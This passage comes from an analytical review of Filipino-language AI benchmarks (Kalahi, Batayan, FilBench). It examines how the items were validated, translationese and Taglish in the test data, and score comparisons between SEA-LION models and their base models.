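All 17 focus-group participants lived in Metro Manila and had spent most of their lives there. None was older than 54, and 12 were professionals aged 25 to 34. The test is also written in the Tagalog of educated Manila speakers. Montalan and colleagues acknowledge that people with other upbringings may see Filipino culture differently, and they don't claim to cover all of it. That caveat is fair for the dataset, but it doesn't justify the phrase "average Filipino", which they use throughout. A farmer in the Visayas might answer many of these prompts differently, and a grandmother might answer differently about the *mano*.

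They respond to the concern about the small number of validators by noting that the three agreed well beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.761, where 1 is perfect agreement) and that future work should have many more Filipinos take the test. The agreement shows that the answer key is consistent but not that it is representative, because three people with similar backgrounds could agree with each other and still differ from most Filipinos.

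In the hardest case, a parent who is not rich asks what to do for an eight-year-old with severe flu. Gemma suggested rest, plenty of water and soft, nutritious food, which Montalan and colleagues call culturally relevant. They call Llama's suggestion to take the child to hospital irrelevant, because medical care in the Philippines can be expensive and lower- and middle-income parents would not think of a hospital first.

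They have a point, since the parent mentioned money and advice that someone can't afford is not much use. But the parent also called the illness severe, and severe flu can kill a child. In a longer excerpt in the appendix, Llama's answer also included calling local health services, which might be able to provide medicine. A parent without much money could probably do that. A good answer would probably cover care at home, the danger signs that mean the child needs a doctor at once, and where to find free or cheap treatment.

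Kalahi uses what people usually do as the standard for both etiquette and advice. This works well for the *mano*, because a greeting is right if everyone involved regards it as right, but it works poorly for medicine. If poor families avoid hospitals because of the cost, their behaviour reflects a constraint at least as much as a value, and a model that copies it may leave the child worse off. The same doubt applies to a prompt about a high-school student whose relatives offer alcohol. Kalahi's best answer is to try a little, if the student's parents allow it and the relatives can keep watch. Many families may well do this, but a cautious adviser could reasonably say no.

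In a survey reported in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), more than 80% of respondents considered cultural alignment at least "somewhat necessary", and the need was particularly clear in areas such as personal advice. But users may want a model to understand their values without wanting it to recommend whatever their neighbours would do. A high Kalahi score is stronger evidence that a model knows what is customary in Manila than that it gives Filipinos good advice.

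### Kalahi since 2024

Researchers outside AI Singapore have reused Kalahi in FilBench, and AI Singapore has changed the format twice. AI Singapore (2025) described it as a multiple-choice test with "most relevant, relevant and irrelevant options". For the 2026 version of SEA-HELM, the team added a task with no options. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, the model writes its own answer, and another LLM grades it against criteria specific to each prompt.

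This fixes a weakness, since the 2024 ratings showed how much the answers a model chooses can differ from those it writes. But it is in tension with the original paper, in which Montalan and colleagues wrote that Western bias made commercial LLMs unsuitable for judging cultural topics. Criteria for each prompt should help, because the judge then needs less cultural knowledge.

Recent evidence on such judges is mixed. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of cultural assistance in East and Southeast Asia, compared an LLM judge with 42 human annotators. The judge matched the human consensus 90.1% of the time, slightly better than the humans matched one another. The researchers still would not let it replace experts in deciding what is culturally true. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of AI-generated stories in five African communities, found that LLM judges closely tracked the ratings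 of Luo representatives but scored stories for the Xichangana community 35 to 45 points higher than that community's representatives did. A judge that works for one culture can therefore fail badly for another. *SEA-LION-v4.8* does not compare Kalahi's judge with Filipino raters.

*SEA-LION-v4.8*, which has the newest scores, combines Kalahi with SEA-NLI, a test of whether models can work out cultural relationships between things, into one "Cultural" score for Filipino. The larger SEA-LION model scores 71.72, against 53.07 for the NVIDIA model it is based on. The smaller one scores 65.38, barely ahead of the 64.29 of one of the two NVIDIA models in the comparison. On SEA-HELM's scale, where guessing counts as zero, the best MC1 result of 2024 would be about 29 and the human validators' about 86. Models have very likely improved a good deal since 2024, but the tasks have changed too much to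 measure the improvement.

Twenty-four native speakers helped to write, revise or validate Kalahi, whereas *SEA-NLI* (2026) lists three Filipino annotators for the pilot, two for the next stage and one for the final set.

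## How does Batayan test a model's Filipino, and do independent results agree?

Kalahi covers advice and customs, while *Batayan* ("basis" or "ground truth") covers more ordinary language skills, such as following an argument, summarizing an article or translating a sentence. Montalan, Layacan and colleagues (2025) combined eight tasks from seven existing datasets and wrote all the instructions in Filipino. They released the paper in February 2025 and presented a revised version that summer in Vienna at ACL, the leading conference on computational linguistics.

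| Group | Task | What the model does | Source dataset | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Paraphrase identification | Decides whether two sentences mean the same | PAWS | 400 |
| Understanding | Question answering | Picks one of four answers about a passage | Belebele | 100 |
| Understanding | Sentiment analysis | Labels a tweet positive, negative or neutral | Philippine election tweets | 600 |
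| Understanding | Toxicity detection | Labels a tweet clean or toxic | Philippine election tweets | 400 |
| Reasoning | Causal reasoning | Picks the likelier cause or effect of an event | Balanced COPA | 400 |
| Reasoning | Natural language inference | Decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | XNLI | 600 |
| Generation | Summarization | Condenses a news article into a sentence or two | XL-Sum | 100 |
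| Generation | Translation | Translates between English and Filipino | FLORES 200 | 1,200 |

The total of 3,800 items counts each of 600 translation pairs twice, once in each direction. The paraphrase task is harder than it sounds because PAWS pairs sentences that share nearly all their words. In an invented example, "Ana lent Ben money" and "Ben lent Ana money" differ in Filipino only in which name follows *ni* and which follows *si*.

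Only 1,000 of Batayan's 3,800 items, the tweets, were originally written in Filipino. The rest derive from English text, much of it from Wikipedia and news sites. A model could therefore do well on Batayan while knowing little about the Philippines, which is a good reason to read its score alongside Kalahi's.

In the February version, the team wrote that four of the tasks (summarization, causal reasoning, inference and paraphrase) had no native Filipino dataset. In the ACL version, Montalan and colleagues claim only three new tasks. The task they no longer count as new may be inference, which has had a large Filipino dataset, NewsPH NLI, since 2021.

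### How native speakers checked the items

The authors did most of the checking themselves, in teams of three. They were native speakers aged 21 to 30 who had spent most of their lives in the Philippines. For each task they drew five times as many items as they needed, discarded those that were very short, very long or badly ungrammatical, and judged the rest for completeness, fluency and sense.

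A complete item consists of well-formed sentences, not headlines or fragments. A fluent item is something a native speaker might have written. *Si Pacquiao ang kamao ng bansa* ("Pacquiao is the fist of the nation") is not fluent, because Filipinos call the boxer the *pambansang kamao*, or "national fist". A sensible item tests the intended skill, so a question with a wrong answer key does not qualify.

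An item had to pass every criterion, and when too few items did, the team repaired some by hand. Montalan and colleagues report how often all three raters passed an item, which they call "joint agreement". For fluency, this ranges from 58.75% for the paraphrase pairs to 99% for the translation texts. A low value could mean that the raters disagreed, but it could also mean that they agreed the sentences were bad.

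Summarization needed more work because earlier researchers had found factual errors in XL-Sum's own summaries. The team wrote new ones in Filipino and kept only those that all three raters considered faithful to the article. On a scale from 0 to 3, these reference summaries averaged 2.64 for fluency but only 1.99 for relevance.

### Why the tweets stayed in Taglish

The tweets date from the 2016 presidential campaign. Montalan and colleagues kept the irregular spelling and the mixture of Tagalog and English, known as Taglish, because many Filipinos write this way on social media. They also cite research that describes Taglish as the country's real common language. Abusive tweets are rarely written in textbook Filipino, so correcting them would have made the test less realistic.

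Three native speakers relabelled the tweets for sentiment, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82). The team balanced the labels because the collection was disproportionately negative about particular politicians. They also favoured tweets on which annotators agreed, because short posts often lack context and sarcasm is hard to spot. Favouring these tweets makes the answer key more reliable, but it makes the test easier than real moderation, where ambiguous posts are the hardest part.

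The toxicity task has a gap in its definitions. The prompt defines *malinis* ("clean") as having no toxicity, and *mapoot* ("toxic", literally "hateful") as having both toxicity and direct attacks on a person. A tweet that abuses a whole religious or ethnic group, but no individual, fits neither label. The tweets are also all about politics, so a good score is weak evidence that a model could moderate a gaming forum, for example. Montalan and colleagues recommend using other datasets for other subjects.

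### Translationese and the word *ay*

In the translated tasks, the main problem was translationese. The team's best example comes from a Belebele passage about a CCTV camera that "would certainly send a strong signal". The existing Tagalog translation was:

*Ang CCTV ay tiyak na magpapadala ng malakas na hudyat*

The team suggests this instead:

*Tiyak na maghahatid ang CCTV ng malakas na pahiwatig*

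The verb *magpapadala* means physically sending something, such as a parcel, so the team replaced it with *maghahatid*, "will bring about". They also replaced *hudyat*, which suggests a signal to start, with *pahiwatig*, which is closer to a reminder or warning. Both original words are reasonable dictionary equivalents of the English ones, which is probably why they were used.

The team also changed the word order. A Filipino sentence usually opens with the predicate, so "the child ate" is *Kumain ang bata*, literally "ate the child". A speaker can instead put the subject first and add *ay*, giving *Ang bata ay kumain*. This inverted order resembles English, and Montalan and colleagues noticed that automatic translations used it unusually often.

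They also label the CCTV sentence a machine translation. This may be wrong, because Belebele's creators reported using human translators. If a person translated the sentence, it shows that people produce translationese too.

Other problems had no neat solution. The Tagalog version of Belebele translated the photography term "rule of thirds" word for word as *tuntunin ng mga sangkatlo*, which makes no sense in Filipino, so the team put the English term back.

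Scholars disagree about whether the *ay* order is unnatural. Filipino grammar books call the predicate-first order *karaniwang ayos* ("usual order") and the inverted *ay* order *di-karaniwang ayos* ("unusual order"). Montalan and colleagues cite a university stylebook by Alvin Yapan that treats the predicate-first order as the normal pattern of Filipino speech. They also cite Emma Magracia, who argued in 2001 that the inverted order is grammatical but reflects the influence of English on how the speaker thinks. But Emmanuel Jayson Bolata argued in 2022 that inversion is a necessary part of "discourse continuity", or connecting a sentence to what came before. Barbara Fox's 1985 work suggests that more complex sentences are more likely to use the inverted order.

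The team's experience partly supports Bolata and Fox. The team could put the short causal-reasoning sentences into the usual word order, but some of the longer inference sentences needed *ay*. They accept that the choice is subjective and that Batayan may be inconsistent about it.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because a sentence with *ay* can be good while a page full of them sounds translated. How many are natural depends on the genre, since formal writing uses inversion more than speech does. Much of Batayan is encyclopedia and news text, so reviewers who prefer the spoken order could overcorrect. Counting *ay* in translated news and in news that Filipinos wrote themselves would help settle this, but the February version doesn't include this count. It also doesn't compare models' scores on the original and revised sentences. Native speakers clearly dislike translationese,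 but without that comparison it is hard to know how much it distorts a benchmark's results.

### The February 2025 results

The February results cover eight open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Montalan and colleagues later tested commercial models as well for the ACL version. The scores in the table are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The last column is a plain average of the six tasks.

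| Model | Sentiment | Toxicity | Inference | Causal | Paraphrase | Questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v3 9B (from Gemma) | 75.99 | 73.12 | 68.31 | 92.75 | 82.02 | 82.80 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.72 | 64.26 | 60.61 | 91.25 | 82.50 | 83.96 | 75.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 8B (from Llama) | 51.18 | 61.24 | 66.26 | 79.70 | 74.98 | 80.69 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.42 | 61.05 | 58.75 | 45.76 | 84.45 | 69.11 | 64.4 |
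| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.54 | 49.76 | 57.64 | 73.21 | 60.94 | 73.97 | 61.3 |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | 70.79 | 63.26 | 20.07 | 71.91 | 36.98 | 49.68 | 52.1 |
| Sailor2 8B | 48.40 | 47.48 | 24.05 | 19.82 | 48.93 | 59.48 | 41.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 57.44 | 34.39 | 25.27 | 1.96 | 33.94 | 2.97 | 26.0 |

The most informative comparison is between each SEA-LION model and the model its developers started from. The Gemma-based SEA-LION beats Gemma by about five points on sentiment, nine on toxicity and eight on inference. With 400 to 600 items per task, these gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. Gemma leads slightly on paraphrase and question answering, by roughly two items and one item respectively. The Llama-based SEA-LION improves on Llama by almost eight points on average.

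Montalan and colleagues suggest that regional training helps a model handle code-switching and cultural context, which would explain the better results on tweets. The Llama-based model only partly fits this explanation, since it gained 11 points on toxicity but lost one on sentiment. They also conclude that models with explicit Filipino support generally do better. This is true of SEA-LION, but SeaLLMs and Sailor2, also built for Southeast Asia, have lower averages than Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

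Some of the lowest scores probably have little to do with Filipino. Aya scored 1.96 on causal reasoning, where guessing between the two options would score about 50. The team reports that Aya mostly failed to handle the Filipino instructions, so it may have lost many of its points for not following SEA-HELM's strict answer format.

Two of the paper's other claims don't fit its numbers well. One is that larger models generally did better, which is hard to show when all the models have between seven and nine billion parameters. The other is that models with Filipino support did better on ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording follows the reference summary. Llama 3.1 8B, which Montalan and colleagues describe as lacking such support, got the best score of all. The supported models are ahead on average only because Aya's score of 1.39 pulls down the average of the others.

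Regional training made the biggest difference in translation into Filipino. On MetricX-24, which uses a trained model to rate translations, the Llama-based SEA-LION scored 82.46, compared with 51.92 for Llama itself. Qwen was the best model at spotting paraphrases but scored only 34.23 on translation, so a model can apparently read Filipino fairly well and still write it badly.

### What FilBench found

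*FilBench* is an outside check on SEA-LION's results. None of its five researchers lists AI Singapore as an employer, though at least four co-authored SEACrowd with Montalan. The researchers chose tasks after surveying research on Philippine languages from 2006 to 2023, and tested 27 models in Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano.

GPT-4o came first with 72.23. (The results table has 72.73, but the four category scores average 72.23.) SEA-LION v3 70B was the best regional model, in fifth place with 61.07. Both benchmarks include some of the same pairs of models, before and after AI Singapore's training:

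| Starting model | Batayan average, before → after | FilBench score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.6 → 79.2 | 53.33 → 56.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3 → 69.0 | 47.38 → 50.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Not in the February version | 59.66 → 61.07 |

The training raises scores on each benchmark. The benchmarks use different scales, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. The gain for the 70-billion-parameter model is small enough that the margins of error overlap. Still, SEA-LION's advantage does not depend on AI Singapore's choice of tasks.

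Model size matters more than regional training. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version scores 12 points higher than its 8-billion-parameter version, while regional training adds between one and three points. Across the open models of known size that *FilBench* compares, the rank correlation between size and score is 0.81. But the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION slightly outscored Gemma 2 27B, which is three times its size. That result may be more useful to a Philippine school or small company, because large models are expensive to run.

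Larger datasets count for more in FilBench's category scores. About 95% of the "cultural knowledge" score comes from Global MMLU, a translated general-knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. Kalahi has 150 questions and contributes about 1%, so a model could fail it completely and lose less than one point.

NewsPH NLI makes up about 98% of the reading comprehension score. On the FilBench leaderboard, SEA-LION v3 70B scores 52.87 on this dataset and GPT-4o scores 80. On Belebele's Filipino passages, they score almost the same, at 91.67 and 92.11. NewsPH NLI therefore accounts for more than half of GPT-4o's 11-point overall lead, and translation accounts for the rest. SEA-LION is slightly ahead in the other two categories. The much smaller SeaLLMs 3 7B also beats SEA-LION v3 70B in reading comprehension, by 62.47 to 53.56, so this category may be a poor measure of how well a model reads Filipino.

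Translation is the weakest category for most models, with an average score of 17.03. Even the 9-billion-parameter SEA-LION, which scored highest on Batayan's translation into Filipino, gets only 17.10. One reason is that the *FilBench* team scores translations with ROUGE-L, which penalizes extra words. They found that models often translated into the wrong language, invented material or kept writing until they hit the length limit. Those are real faults, but a reader who ignored the extra text might still find a decent translation.

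### Do models disagree about Filipino culture?

The *FilBench* team also measured how far models agreed with one another on each task, using Fleiss' kappa. With P for the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ for the rate expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance. On Kalahi, κ was 0.403 among the Southeast Asian models and 0.187 among the top five other models. The researchers call the disagreement on cultural tasks "alarming" and infer that models interpret cultural content in fundamentally different ways.

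That inference looks too strong. According to the FilBench leaderboard, those top five models chose the right Kalahi answer on 81% to 89% of items, so any two of them must have given the same right answer on at least 65%. Kappa can still be low because, when nearly all answers are right, the agreement expected by chance (Pₑ) is already high. If answers are counted only as right or wrong, Pₑ here is about 0.76, and a κ of 0.187 corresponds to actual agreement of about 81%. The same five models had an even lower κ, 0.174, on text classification, which is not really a cultural task. Montalan and colleagues avoided kappa in Batayan's item checks partly because they consider such corrections for chance unsuitable for yes-or-no judgements.

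The regional models agreed more, but some of them come from the same developers and probably share training data, so they could be making the same mistakes.

Kalahi scores also depend heavily on the test's format. Gemma 2 9B scored 40.7% in the original 2024 test, which compared the probabilities of the answers, and 82.67% in FilBench, where it could see the options and choose. SEA-LION v3 70B reached 90%, about the same as Kalahi's human validators (89.1%). Good models now score close to the ceiling on the multiple-choice version, so it can barely separate them.

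### Newer models

GPT-4o still led the FilBench leaderboard in November 2025, with 74.27, after its translation score rose. Newer entries scored lower, including Qwen3 32B (57.65) and SEA-LION v3.5 70B (55.86), which was five points below SEA-LION v3. The GPT-4o version on the list dates from August 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

SEA-HELM, which includes Batayan, has newer entries, but the reported rankings come mostly from organizations with a stake in them. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* ranks the SEA-LION v4 model built from Google's own Gemma 3 first for Filipino and fourth of 55 models overall. A Qwen-based version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Computer Weekly attributes the same claim to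 AI Singapore. By May 2026, AI Singapore had moved on to version 4.5, which is based on Qwen3.6, according to its *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* (2026).

General models are improving too. In *gemma4 SEA*, a private developer reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B scored almost four points higher in Filipino than a rival 27-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person's partial run of SEA-HELM. None of these rankings shows how a current model does on Batayan's individual tasks, such as judging Taglish tweets or writing a summary.

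Researchers elsewhere have also begun to test models in Filipino for things Batayan leaves out. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) introduces a benchmark for bias in models that answer questions in Filipino.
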